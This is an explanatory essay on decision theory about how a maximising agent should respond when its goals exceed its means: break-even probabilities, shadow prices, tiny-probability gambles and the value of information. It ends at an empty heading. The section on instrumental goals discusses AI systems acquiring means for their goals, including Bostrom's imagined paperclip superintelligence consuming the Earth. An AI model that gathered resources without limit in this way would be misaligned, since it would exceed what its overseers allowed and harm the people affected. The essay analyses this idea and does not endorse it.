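# When a maximising agent's goals exceed its means: giving up the goal or changing the constraints

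## What it means for a goal to exceed an agent's means

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among its options, given what it values and how likely it thinks each outcome is. Its standard problems start with a fixed list of options. In many real decisions, however, the agent values something that none of its present options will bring about. It might then pursue other things, spend resources on getting better options, or stop wanting what it cannot have. Economists, decision theorists and philosophers of practical reason have each studied parts of the question of how it should choose among these responses.

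A baker wants to buy the building her shop is in. The owner is asking $300,000. She has $60,000 in savings and her bank will lend her at most $160,000, so she is $80,000 short. She could spend the savings on refitting the shop, which she would also like. She could take extra catering jobs for two years and go back to the bank with better accounts. Or she could give up on the building.

### The standard problem

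A *constraint* is anything that limits an agent's options, such as a budget, a deadline, a missing skill, a fact the agent does not know, or a rule. The remaining options make up the agent's *choice set*. The baker's choice set contains the refit but not the purchase, and the constraint is money.

An option rarely leads to one certain result, so decision theorists treat each option as a *lottery*, a list of possible outcomes with the probability of each. A *utility function* gives every final outcome a number that records how strongly the agent prefers it, and these numbers express the agent's final goals. They are derived from the agent's preferences among lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok as a holiday, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Suppose Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1. If she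 is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, so Amsterdam could equally be 1 and Cardiff 5, with Bangkok at 4, but her preferences fix the relative distances between the numbers.

We can assign the baker's utilities in the same way, with 0 for her present situation and 1 for owning the building. If 30% is the lowest chance of owning the building she would accept in place of a guaranteed refit, the refit has a utility of 0.3.

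A *maximiser* is an agent that always chooses an available option with the highest expected utility. Write A for its choice set, P(s | a) for the probability that option a leads to outcome s, and u(s) for the utility of s. The standard problem is:

choose a in A so that EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) · u(s) is as large as possible, where the sum runs over all outcomes s.

Let g be the outcome in which the baker owns the building, and suppose that P(g | a) = 0 for every option a in A. The term for g is then zero in every sum, so u(g) has no effect on what she chooses. She would still refit the shop if she valued the building a thousand times more.

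Strict impossibility is rare, though. Suppose she could stake her savings on a venture with a 5% chance of paying enough to buy the building and a 95% chance of losing everything, and suppose she values losing everything at −0.2. The venture has an expected value of 0.05 × 1 − 0.95 × 0.2 = −0.14, well below the refit. The building is then out of reach in a looser sense, because no option that gives her a chance of getting it is worth taking. In this sense, the strength of her desire does matter. If she valued the building at 10, with everything else unchanged, the venture's expected value would be 0.31, narrowly above the refit.

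All of this takes A as given. The economist Herbert Simon made this assumption explicit in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), where he listed three common constraints in models of rational choice that are "not themselves the objects of rational calculation": the set of alternatives, the relationships that determine the pay-off from each alternative, and the preference ordering among pay-offs. He pointed out that anyone who builds such a model makes an implicit assumption about which variables the agent controls and which it must take as fixed. Some of the fixed variables are inside the agent, such as an animal's top speed and its capacity to compute, both of which limit its options.

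The mathematics allows us to add "cater for two years, then go back to the bank" to A as one more option, so whether the building is out of reach depends partly on how the modeller draws the choice set. If A holds only what the baker can do this month, the building is out of reach. If A holds plans that run for years, it may well be within reach. A could even hold complete plans for a life, which would include every possible way of gaining new options. Kim, in *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality*, considers this picture and rejects it as a standard for people, because no human being can grasp a description of the world detailed enough to compare such plans. Simon's more modest method scores an option at each step on its immediate pay-off and on the position in which it leaves the agent for later choices. His examples of the second were saving and liquidity.

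Simon's own agent looks for an option that is good enough, rather than maximising. When it finds none, it either lowers its standard or widens its search. Simon called an agent more persistent the more it relies on widening its search. In his model, widening the search means considering more of the available options, A, without changing A itself. A baker who discovers a loan scheme she had overlooked has widened her search in this sense, whereas a baker who earns a better credit record has acquired an option that did not exist before. Simon also noted that if pay-offs and search costs could be measured on one scale, one could speak of an optimal degree of persistence, but he doubted that real organisms know those costs. His doubt is a good reason to be cautious about using the maximiser's answer as advice to people, but we can still work that answer out.

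### Three shapes of goal

How bad it is for a goal to be out of reach depends on what partial success is worth.

A *threshold goal* has utility 1 at or above some level and 0 below it, so partial achievement counts for nothing. The baker's goal of owning the building is a threshold goal, since $220,000 buys no part of it. If no option reaches the threshold, all her options are equal with respect to this goal, and her money is useful only for other goals. Simon used pay-offs of this kind for a man selling a house, who regards $15,000 as acceptable and anything less as unsatisfactory. One objection is that a rational seller prefers $25,000 to $16,000. Simon replied that offers may arrive one at a time, so that the seller only has to accept or refuse each one, and that the two-valued function may reasonably approximate a smooth one that rises steeply and then flattens. Many goals that people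 describe as all or nothing are probably approximations of this sort, so it is worth checking whether partial progress has value before dismissing it.

Some goals are graded but bounded. Suppose the owner divides the building into ten units at $30,000 each, and the baker wants as many as possible, with each unit adding a tenth to her utility. Her $220,000 buys seven. She is as far as before from affording the whole building, but she can still rank her options by how many units each gets her, and she can get most of what she wanted without loosening any constraint.

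An *open-ended goal* is a goal for which more is always better. Suppose the baker wants to give as much bread as she can to the town's food bank. She could never complete this goal, even with a hundred times her money. No choice set would let her complete it, so being unable to complete it is no reason to stop. A particular amount, such as a million loaves, may be beyond her, but no amount is the target. She has to keep deciding whether giving more bread is worth what she would give up for it, because more bread is always better but may still be worth less than a new oven.

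If more is always better, utility may still be bounded or unbounded. If x loaves have utility x/(x + 1,000), each extra loaf adds less than the one before, and utility keeps rising but never reaches 1. If utility equals x, it has no upper limit, and expected-utility theory can give implausible results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) covers the best-known case, the St. Petersburg gamble. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and the prize is 2ⁿ units of utility if the first heads comes on flip n. Each possible n contributes (1/2ⁿ) × 2ⁿ = 1 to the expected utility, so the sum is infinite. A maximiser would give up any certain finite outcome for this gamble. It would also be indifferent between the gamble and a version that always pays one unit more, which seems plainly wrong. Some theorists conclude that utility ought to be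 bounded, while others amend the rule for comparing gambles. An open-ended goal with diminishing, bounded utility avoids the problem.

### Four responses

The baker has four ways to respond.

- She can do the best possible within her constraints. If she can buy by the unit, that may mean buying seven. If the building is all or nothing, it means taking her *fallback*, the best she can do for her other ends without pursuing the building, which here is the refit.
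- She can *invest in a constraint*: spend resources now in order to have a better choice set later. The two years of catering are an investment in her borrowing limit. A course in negotiation would work on a different constraint.
- She can *abandon the goal*. She stops saving for the building and stops asking about it, but she still values it.
- She can *rewrite the goal*, so that owning the building no longer has the utility it had. She becomes someone who would as soon rent.

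Of the givens Simon lists, investing changes the set of alternatives and rewriting the goal changes the preference ordering. The other two responses, doing one's best and abandoning the goal, change neither. An observer cannot tell these two apart when the goal is a threshold the agent cannot reach, because doing her best then means acting for her other ends. They differ when the goal is graded, since a baker who buys seven units is still pursuing her goal.

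Abandoning a goal and rewriting it are easy to confuse because they can lead to the same choices. As long as every option gives the building a probability of zero, u(g) drops out of the algebra given earlier, so a baker who has abandoned the goal and a baker who has rewritten it will both refit their shops. If the owner then cuts the price to $200,000, the first baker buys, because her utility function still assigns 1 to the building and 0.3 to the refit. The second baker may not. The two also differ before any such offer arrives, since a chance to loosen the constraint is worth something to the first baker and perhaps nothing to the second. Whether a maximiser could have reason to rewrite its own goals is a harder question, because it would have to judge the change by its current utility function.

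### The means-end norm

Philosophers of practical reason usually discuss this problem in terms of intentions. Their central norm is roughly that you should take the necessary means to your end or give up the end. Broome (2005), in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, states it more carefully. Rationality requires of you that, if you intend an end and believe that some means is necessary to it, you intend the means. He exempts means that will come about anyway. For example, the Queen must be awake at six to catch her plane, but she will be up at five to feed the corgis, so she can be perfectly rational without intending to be awake at six.

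The implications of that sentence depend on where "requires" goes. On a narrow-scope reading, if you have the intention and the belief, rationality requires you to intend the means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) illustrates the problem with a ruler who intends to stay in power and believes that he must intend to kill his rival to do so. If what rationality requires is also what one ought to do, the narrow reading implies that he ought to intend the murder. Broome defends a wide-scope reading, on which the requirement covers the whole conditional. The ruler can satisfy it by intending the murder, by giving up the intention to stay in power, or by revising his belief that the murder is necessary. He may not keep the intention and the belief without intending the means.

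Joseph Raz, whose paper Broome was answering, argued that the bad conclusion still follows, because if you have reason to either drop the end or take the means, you have a reason for each. Broome thinks this is a mistake. You may have reason to avoid hunger this afternoon, and both eating lunch and killing yourself would achieve that, but it does not follow that you have any reason to kill yourself. He leaves open whether the demands of rationality give us reasons at all. Two years later, in *Is rationality normative?* (Broome 2007), he was still agnostic but inclined to think that they do.

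The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* describes a problem of symmetry for the wide-scope reading, which treats every way out of the incoherence alike even though they do not seem alike. The baker could comply by talking herself into believing that the owner will accept $220,000, but that looks much less rational than raising the money or dropping the plan. Defenders of the wide-scope reading have replies. Even if those succeed, the norm rules out only one combination of attitudes, so it leaves open whether to take the means or give up the end.

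In this literature, "giving up the end" means ceasing to intend it, which corresponds to abandoning a goal rather than rewriting it. The baker can drop her intention to buy the building without changing her utility function. Another objection to wide scope is that an agent unable to give up its end can comply only by taking the means, however terrible. Having permanently fixed final goals does not by itself put an agent in that position, because it can still stop intending to achieve one of them.

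A utility function adds a way to weigh the end against the agent's other ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on instrumental rationality describes a man who wants health above all but intends, out of habit, to have a smoke, and therefore intends to light up. He satisfies the means-end norm, but he doesn't maximise a utility function that puts health far above the cigarette. A utility function also takes probabilities into account, whereas the norm covers only means that the agent outright believes to be necessary. Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, connects the two approaches by assuming that it is rational to form and revise intentions so as to maximise the expectation of some kind of value, although which kind is a further question. Neither approach provides a standard for judging the end itself, so a madman who most wants a nuclear war and presses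 the button is coherent by both.

The means-end norm permits the baker to choose either the two years of catering or the refit, provided that she drops the intention to buy if she chooses the refit. Given her utilities, however, the catering plan beats the refit only if its chance of success is above 30%, assuming that it would end either with the building or with her back where she started. That threshold doesn't include the drawbacks of the two years themselves.

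## Working out whether changing a constraint is worth its cost

Suppose the two years of catering would lower the baker's utility by 0.1 whether or not the bank lends to her at the end. Success would then give her a utility of 0.9 instead of 1, and failure −0.1 instead of 0. If p is her chance of success, the plan has an expected utility of 0.9p − 0.1(1 − p) = p − 0.1. The refit has a utility of 0.3, so the plan is better only if p is above 0.4.

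The same calculation works for any investment in a constraint. The agent starts by valuing its fallback, because that is what it puts at risk by investing. It then lists the ways it could loosen the constraint and estimates, for each of them, the cost, the chance of success and the position it would be in after a failure. Finally it compares expected utilities, with the fallback as one of the candidates. Write F for the utility of the fallback, S for the utility after a successful investment and L for the utility after a failed one. Investing beats the fallback when

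pS + (1 − p)L > F, which is the same as p > (F − L) / (S − L).

The right-hand side is the *break-even probability*. Its numerator is what the agent loses if it tries and fails, compared with never having tried. Its denominator is how much better off the agent is if it succeeds than if it fails.

### A worked example

An agent has 10 units of some resource, such as money or time. It has a threshold goal that takes 16 units and has a utility of 100. Each unit it spends on its other goals yields a utility of 4, so if it gives up the threshold goal, it can get 40 by spending all 10 units on the others. It could instead spend 4 units on an attempt to get more. The attempt succeeds with probability p, leaving the agent with 16 units. If it fails, the agent has only the 6 units it held back.

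After a success, the agent spends all 16 units on the goal and gets 100, since the same units would bring only 64 through its other ends. After a failure, its 6 remaining units bring 24. If p is the chance of success, investing has an expected utility of 100p + 24(1 − p) = 24 + 76p, which exceeds the fallback's 40 when p is above 16/76, or about 0.21. With an even chance of success, investing has an expected utility of 62. With a one in ten chance, the figure is 31.6, so the agent should take its fallback.

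If an open-ended goal that yields 4 per unit replaces the threshold goal, using the 10 units immediately yields 40. A successful investment yields 64 and a failed one 24, so investing is worth 24 + 40p. The break-even probability rises to 0.4 because the agent gains less from success than before, while it loses the same amount from failure.

At p = 0.4, investing leaves the agent with 10 units on average, the number it started with. An agent that values every unit equally should therefore invest only if p is above 0.4. The agent with the threshold goal should accept worse odds. At p = 0.3 it would end up with only 9 units on average, yet investing is worth 46.8 to it because the extra units would let it reach the threshold if the investment succeeds.

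Economists have used this point to explain why cautious people gamble. According to the note *indivisibilities and lotteries*, even risk-averse agents will buy lottery tickets to "jump across" an indivisible purchase such as a holiday home, although the very poor and the very rich will not. The rich can already afford the home, and the poor presumably have more urgent uses for the price of a ticket. The note credits the basic idea to Ng's *Why do People Buy Lottery Tickets?* (1965). The reasoning can fail if the good comes in a continuum of qualities, probably because people can then settle for a slightly smaller house.

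In the extreme case, the agent has the threshold goal and no other ends. Its fallback and a failed attempt are both worth 0. Investing is worth 100p, so any positive chance of success is enough to justify it. The agent would make the same choice if the goal had a utility of 1 instead of 100, because it has nothing to weigh the goal against.

### Competing ends and difficulty

These cases suggest varying the value of the other ends while keeping the goal fixed. If each unit used for other ends yields w, the fallback is worth 10w and a failed attempt leaves 6w. As long as 16w is below 100, the break-even probability is 4w / (100 − 6w).

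| Utility per unit from other ends | Fallback | After failure | After success | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | any above 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 100 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 20 | 12 | 100 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 40 | 24 | 100 | 0.21 |
| 6 | 60 | 36 | 100 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 80 | 48 | 128 | 0.40 |

In the last row, the agent would not pursue the goal even with 16 units. It would spend them on its other ends, which bring 128, and it invests only to serve those ends.

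The goal is equally hard to reach in every row, since the agent is always 6 units short and an attempt always uses 4 units. If the attempt has a 10% chance of success, an agent whose other ends yield 2 per unit or less should invest, and one whose other ends yield 4 or more should not. So a low chance of success justifies abandoning a goal only if the agent has something better to do with the resources. People who say they gave up because something was too hard may well have been right to, but a complete reason would include what else they could have done with the effort.

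For this to hold, "other ends" has to include comfort, safety and rest, because an exhausting attempt has a downside even for someone with no other plans. Difficulty makes an attempt pointless when it reduces the chance of success to zero, but even then an agent with no other use for its resources gains nothing by stopping.

### Choosing among several investments

Passing the break-even test is necessary but not sufficient, because several investments may pass it. Suppose the agent whose other ends yield 4 per unit has three ways of getting to 16 units. Applying for a grant costs 1 unit and has a 10% chance of working. A training course costs 4 units and has a 30% chance. Starting a business costs 8 units and has a 40% chance. Failure would leave the agent with 9, 6 or 2 units respectively, so the expected utilities are:

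- grant: 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 36 = 42.4
- course: 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 24 = 46.8
- business: 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 8 = 44.8

All three beat the fallback of 40. The course is the best, although the grant is cheaper and the business is more likely to succeed. An agent that could apply for the grant first and take the course only if refused would have a fourth plan to compare, in which it spends in stages.

Comparing plans also takes effort. Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, accounts for this effort with a formula taken from Leibfried and Braun. The agent starts with some probability of choosing each option, and thinking changes those probabilities. The formula multiplies expected utility by 1 − β and subtracts β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. The number β, between 0 and 1,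 sets how heavily the effort of thinking counts. An agent that starts out strongly inclined towards its fallback would have to change its probabilities more to choose investing, so it may reasonably keep the fallback when investing is only slightly better.

### The shadow price

When an agent can loosen a constraint a little at a time, it needs to know what one more unit is worth. The *shadow price* of a constraint is the gain in the best attainable utility from loosening it by one small unit. Economists usually find it with Lagrange multipliers.

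Take an agent that divides b units between two graded ends, x units to one and y to the other. Its utility is 12√x + 16√y, so each end brings diminishing returns. It has to maximise this subject to x + y = b. Lagrange's method folds the constraint into a single expression, the Lagrangian:

12√x + 16√y − λ(x + y − b).

Setting its derivatives with respect to x and y to zero gives 6/√x = λ and 8/√y = λ. The last small unit spent on either end therefore brings the same utility, λ. Otherwise, the agent could do better by moving some of the resource from one end to the other. Solving for x and y gives x = 36/λ² and y = 64/λ², which must add up to b, so λ = 10/√b. Substituting x and y into the utility function gives the best attainable utility, V(b) = 20√b.

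The derivative of 20√b is 10/√b, which is λ again. This holds in general. If the agent receives a small extra amount db and divides it into dx and dy, its utility rises by λdx + λdy = λdb. So λ, the *Lagrange multiplier*, is the shadow price. The tutorial *Optimization with an equality constraint* checks this on a simpler problem, maximising x² subject to x = c. The maximum value is c², and its derivative and the multiplier are both 2c.

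Suppose this agent starts with b = 10 and loses 2.5 utility for each unit it adds, perhaps because getting units takes tiring work. The shadow price at b = 10 is about 3.16, so the first unit is worth adding. The agent should keep adding units until the shadow price, 10/√b, falls to 2.5, at b = 16. By then its best attainable utility, before subtracting the loss from the work, has risen from 63.2 to 80, a gain of 16.8 for a loss of 15. A seventeenth unit would add only 2.46, which is less than the 2.5 the agent would lose by getting it.

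Multiplying the initial shadow price by six would have given an estimate of 19 for the six units, which is somewhat too high. Under diminishing returns, this kind of estimate is always too high. So if one more unit isn't worth its cost at the start, no larger number will be either, and the agent can stop looking.

An agent often faces several constraints at once, each with its own shadow price. The notes *The method of Lagrange multipliers* give the example of a factory with limited resources, where each multiplier is the extra profit from a little more of one resource. If the factory doesn't use up a resource, its multiplier is zero. For example, a delivery firm with idle vans and too few drivers gains nothing from another van.

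The result also assumes that nobody else reacts. *The Lagrange multiplier is not the shadow value of the limiting resource* proves that the multiplier stops measuring the value of a resource to an agent once several agents respond to one another strategically. If the owner of the baker's building hears that the bank has raised her borrowing limit, he may raise his price, and the extra borrowing power is then worth less to her than it would have been at the old price.

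### Why thresholds defeat the shadow price

In the worked example, the agent has 10 units and can't reach its goal. Six more units would raise its best attainable utility from 40 to 100, a gain of 60, because the first five would add 4 each and the sixth would add 40. The shadow price is 4, the utility from spending one more unit on the agent's other ends, so using it to value all six units gives only 24.

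The error can reverse a decision. Suppose the agent gives up 7 utility for each unit it buys. Judging by the shadow price, it would buy none. Buying all six uses 42 utility and brings 60, a net gain of 18, but buying only five uses 35 and brings 20, a net loss of 15. With a threshold goal, the agent therefore has to compare totals for the whole project, and it should be wary of making only part of the investment.

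If the baker can pay for the refit out of savings, she has no use for a slightly larger loan, so the shadow price of her borrowing limit is zero. But an extra $80,000 would get her the building.

Uncertainty about the threshold makes the shadow price more useful. Suppose the goal is equally likely to need any whole number of units from 11 to 20, and the agent will learn the number before it commits any units. The eleventh unit now has a 10% chance of completing what the goal needs, which would bring 100 instead of the 44 that 11 units yield when used for other ends. That unit is worth 4 + 0.1 × 56 = 9.6. By the same reasoning, the sixteenth is worth 7.6 and the twentieth 6. The gain from reaching the goal is now spread over ten units instead of coming all at once at a known threshold, so an agent that pays 7 per unit can buy one at a time until it has 17.

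### How long the agent has to use what it gains

A skill or a credit record lasts for years, so its value depends on how long the agent will have to use it. Economists worked this out for *human capital*, the skills and knowledge that raise a person's earnings. Ben-Porath's *The Production of Human Capital and the Life Cycle of Earnings* (1967) built on work by Gary Becker and others from the preceding decade. These economists argued that people invest in themselves mostly when they are young, mainly because they then have longer to collect the returns. The investment consists largely of earnings they give up.

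Ben-Porath's formula for the value at time t of one more unit of human capital is

P(t) = a / (r + δ) × [1 − e^(−(r + δ)(T − t))],

where a is what the unit earns per year, r is the interest rate, δ is the rate at which skills deteriorate, and T is the end of working life. The table shows its value for a = 1 and r + δ = 0.1.

| Years left | 40 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
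| Value of one more unit | 9.8 | 8.6 | 6.3 | 3.9 | 1.0 | 0 |

Losing 20 years out of 40 lowers the value by about an eighth, while losing 5 out of 10 lowers it by more than a third. Interest and deterioration remove most of the value of distant years, so the end of working life hardly matters until it is fairly close.

In Ben-Porath's model, the cost of producing an extra unit rises with the amount a person produces per year, but this relationship doesn't change with age. People invest until the cost of one more unit equals its value. As that value falls, so does investment, which reaches zero at T. With an infinite horizon, the value would stay at a / (r + δ), which is 10 here, and investment would continue at a constant rate.

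Ben-Porath finds that young people, who have few skills to learn with, may do best to study full time and earn nothing. For them the formula gives only a lower limit on the value of a skill, because the skill also makes later learning easier. The same presumably applies to other resources that help an agent get more resources, which are worth most to an agent that still has a lot of investing to do.

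Whether an investment is worthwhile depends on both its chance of success and the number of periods left. Suppose that spending 4 units, worth 16 in utility, gives the agent an even chance of one extra unit in every remaining period. Each extra unit is worth 4, so the expected return is 2 per period, and ignoring interest, the investment is worthwhile if more than eight periods remain. With a 25% chance, the agent would need more than sixteen. If the agent instead gets a one-off value of 100 for reaching a threshold goal, extra time afterwards adds nothing, and all that matters is whether it can finish before the deadline.

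Ben-Porath assumes that people know when their working life will end and can borrow without limit at a constant interest rate. The baker can't borrow that way, and neither can many people with decades ahead of them. An agent may be unable to make an investment that is well worth making, because it has no way to pay for it until the returns arrive.

He also leaves out leisure. In his model, longer lives should lead people to invest more in education because they will work more over their lifetimes. Hazan (2007), in *Longevity and Lifetime Labor Input*, added leisure to the model and derived a condition on lifetime work that must hold for longer life to raise investment in this way. The condition fails for American men born between 1840 and 1970, and Hazan finds signs of a similar pattern in Western Europe. This weakens the case that longer life explains the growth of schooling across generations,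 at least through that mechanism. It doesn't undermine the point that a given person gets less out of an investment made late in life, but it does suggest measuring the horizon by how much the agent will use what it gains rather than by years left.

### Tiny chances of enormous value

If the goal in the worked example has a utility of S instead of 100, the break-even probability is 16 / (S − 24), which approaches zero as S grows. For a goal with a utility of a little over 16 million, the agent should give up 4 of its 10 units for a one-in-a-million chance of reaching it.

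*The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Naudé, 2022) retells a thought experiment about this called Pascal's mugging. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks for your wallet, which contains $10, and promises to come back with a million dollars. Naudé puts the chance that he keeps his word at 0.0001% and the expected value at $100. In fact, a 0.0001% chance of a million dollars is worth $1, and the chance would have to be 0.01% to be worth $100. Correcting the error hardly helps the victim, though, because the mugger can always promise more.

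*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows how hard it is to avoid conclusions of this kind. You are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He keeps offering new trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by 0.1%. Each trade looks like an improvement. After 50,000 trades, your ticket gives 10^50,000 years with a probability of less than one in 10²¹, and you die that night.

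Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects must have at least one of three unattractive features. A *reckless* theory recommends giving up any sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of some sufficiently large gain. A *timid* theory sometimes refuses a slight drop in probability no matter how much larger the prize becomes. A *non-transitive* theory allows A to be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. The proof uses a series of trades, each of which slightly lowers the chance of winning but greatly increases the prize. If a theory isn't timid, a large enough prize makes each trade an improvement. Transitivity then makes the final tiny chance of an enormous prize better than the original sure thing, so the theory is reckless.

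A common reply is that utility has an upper limit. If no outcome could be worth more than 1,000 to the agent in the worked example, the agent would never spend its 4 units on a chance below about 1.6%. With the bounded utility function for bread, x/(x + 1,000), even a one-in-a-million chance of unlimited bread is worth only about a thousandth of a loaf.

This reply makes the agent timid. Suppose the limit is 1,000 and the agent already has 990 for certain. It will refuse a 2% risk of ending up with nothing, whatever the prize, because 98% of 1,000 is only 980. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that extra years of happy life have bounded value, and they find a bound even harder to accept for bad outcomes, since additional years of suffering don't seem to get less bad. They also argue that on a timid theory, which of our actions are best can depend on events in remote parts of space and time that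 we can't influence. These objections seem strongest against theories of what is good overall. The baker's utility function only describes her preferences, and it isn't odd that there is a limit to what she would risk her savings for.

Another reply is to ignore very small probabilities. Naudé holds that applying expected utility properly requires either this or a bounded utility function. But any cut-off creates problems. An agent that ignores chances below 1% would turn down 500 opportunities with a one-in-200 chance each if it judged them one by one, even though taking them all would give it a 92% chance of at least one success. A cut-off is also timid by Beckstead and Thomas's definition, because no increase in the prize can make up for a drop in probability from just above the cut-off to just below it.

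Philosophers still disagree about whether to accept these reckless verdicts. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, argues that we should, because denying all of them means giving up either transitivity or a weak principle about trade-offs, and has other drawbacks. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, defends theories that avoid them, because it seems fanatical to choose an action that almost certainly won't work over a sure thing of moderate value. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, takes a position in between, holding that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most comprehensive forms of either view.

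This dispute doesn't apply to an agent with one threshold goal and no other ends. Such an agent also pursues tiny chances, but it has no sure thing to give up for them. Recklessness is a worry only when an agent has good alternatives and a goal so valuable that the alternatives hardly count.

### Instrumental goals

An *instrumental* goal is one that an agent pursues only because it helps with some further goal. Investing in changing a constraint amounts to adopting an instrumental goal. Naudé (2023), in a paper mainly about building AI systems that make decisions, describes a consumer who maximises expected utility over bundles of goods and so pursues subgoals such as acquiring money. He then claims more broadly that any smart AI system with a goal-oriented utility function will develop instrumental goals. Naudé, Gries and Dimitri (2024), in a Cambridge University Press chapter with the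 same title, likewise present instrumental goals as a problem that expected-utility theory can help AI researchers deal with.

Naudé doesn't calculate when acquiring the means is worth the cost. In the worked example, an agent with a 15% chance of success should not try to get more units, even though more units would help it. So expected-utility maximisation gives an agent reason to acquire means only when the odds are good enough and the cost is low enough. It also matters whether the goal is open-ended, as two of Naudé's illustrations show. A system whose goal is to drive from A to B has reason to keep its vehicle in working order, but once the vehicle is good enough for the trip, further improvements are of little use. Nick Bostrom's imagined superintelligence, which turns the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories, always has a use for more means because there is no point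 at which its goal is complete.

Naudé also suggests that when an agent fails to reach a goal because its model of the world was wrong, it may respond by changing the goal. A maximiser would normally treat the failure as evidence about its chances, lower its estimate of p, and repeat the calculation with the same utilities. If p is now below the break-even point, it should stop pursuing the goal, but it has no reason yet to value the goal less.

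All of these calculations assume that the agent can list its options and attach probabilities to them. The statistician Leonard Savage called situations where this is possible "small worlds". Naudé, following the economist Ken Binmore, explains that in a small world you can always look before you leap, while in a large world there are bridges you can't cross until you come to them. Naudé's conclusion that relying on expected utility restricts AI systems to narrow applications seems too strong. An agent can still apply the theory outside a small world, but badly, using a list that leaves out important options or probabilities that are little better than guesses. The baker, for example, can reasonably estimate her chance of a larger loan after two years of better accounts, but she can't assign a probability to an opportunity that she will hear about only because she took on the catering.

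## Testing, waiting and stopping before committing

The calculations so far treat an investment as a single decision, but most investments come in steps, and the agent can stop between them. If the baker plans to cater for two years, she can show the bank her accounts after six months and ask whether she is on course for a larger loan.

Take the agent with 10 units and a threshold goal that takes 16, and split its 4-unit expansion into two steps. The first 2 units buy a test that reveals whether the expansion will work, and another 2 complete it. If the result is favourable, which has probability p, the agent completes the expansion and gets 100 as before. If it is unfavourable, the agent stops with 8 units left instead of 6 and gets 32 from its other ends. The plan has an expected utility of

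100p + 32(1 − p) = 32 + 68p.

The one-step version was worth 24 + 76p, so being able to stop adds 8(1 − p). This is the utility of the 2 units the agent saves by stopping, multiplied by the chance that it will need to stop. The break-even probability falls from 0.21 to 8/68, or about 0.12. An agent with a 15% chance of success should turn down the one-step expansion but start the staged one, which is worth 42.2 compared with 40 for the fallback.

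That agent will probably give up after the test. The plan was still worth starting, but only because it included the option of stopping after bad news.

The test doesn't have to be perfect. If it is right nine times in ten, the staged plan is worth 40.5 at p = 0.15, slightly more than the fallback. If the test is right only eight times in ten, the plan is worth 38.8, and the agent should take the fallback.

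### When information is worth having

In this example the test is part of the work, so it adds nothing to the total cost. Many tests do add to the cost, and the agent then needs to know the most it should pay for one. Suppose it could find out for free whether the one-step expansion will work. It would invest after good news and take its fallback after bad news, for an expected value of 100p + 40(1 − p) = 40 + 60p. Without the information, it would take the fallback if p is below 0.21 and invest if p is above it. The information is therefore worth 60p when p is below 0.21 and 16(1 − p) when p is above it.

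This value is highest at the break-even point, where it is about 12.6. At p = 0.9 it is only 1.6, because the agent would almost certainly invest anyway. So information is worth most to an undecided agent, and an agent that is nearly sure should not give up much to become surer.

The value is never negative, and this is an instance of a general theorem that the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. According to *Good's theorem*, the expected utility of making a free observation and then choosing is at least as high as that of choosing immediately. It is strictly higher if no single option would be best whatever the agent observed. Write P(e) for the probability of observing e, and EU(a | e) for the expected utility of option a given that observation. The two values to compare are

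choosing now: max over a of Σ P(e) · EU(a | e)

observing first: Σ P(e) · max over a of EU(a | e).

An agent can't do worse by observing before it chooses, because it can still pick the option it would have picked now, whatever it observes. It can also pick a different option for any observation where that would be better.

Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces similar arguments back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. In one of Hosiasson's examples, a photographer is deciding whether to travel to a country town on Sunday, and he can take his pictures only if the weather is fine. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*,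 extended Good's result to observations that make something more or less probable without making it certain.

According to Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge*, the theorem requires that the observation be free and that making it not change the situation or the options. Skyrms illustrates the second condition with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure it is dry. The baker could make a similar mistake by asking the owner whether he would accept less, if he learns from her question how keen she is and raises the price.

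The agent must also be certain that it will correctly update its probabilities on what it learns and then choose the option with the highest expected utility. An agent that always picks the worst option given what it has learned may be better off knowing less.

Finally, the theorem depends on a decision theory that separates the agent's acts from the states of the world. The theorem fails in *evidential decision theory*, which evaluates an act by what the agent should expect on learning that it will perform that act. In Newcomb's problem, you can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A fairly reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that you would take both. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box. Suppose she lets you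 look inside it first, and her predictions are just as reliable for people who look. Skyrms points out that an evidential decision theorist will presumably refuse to look. If he looks, he will take both boxes whatever he sees, and taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty.

### Waiting when a step cannot be undone

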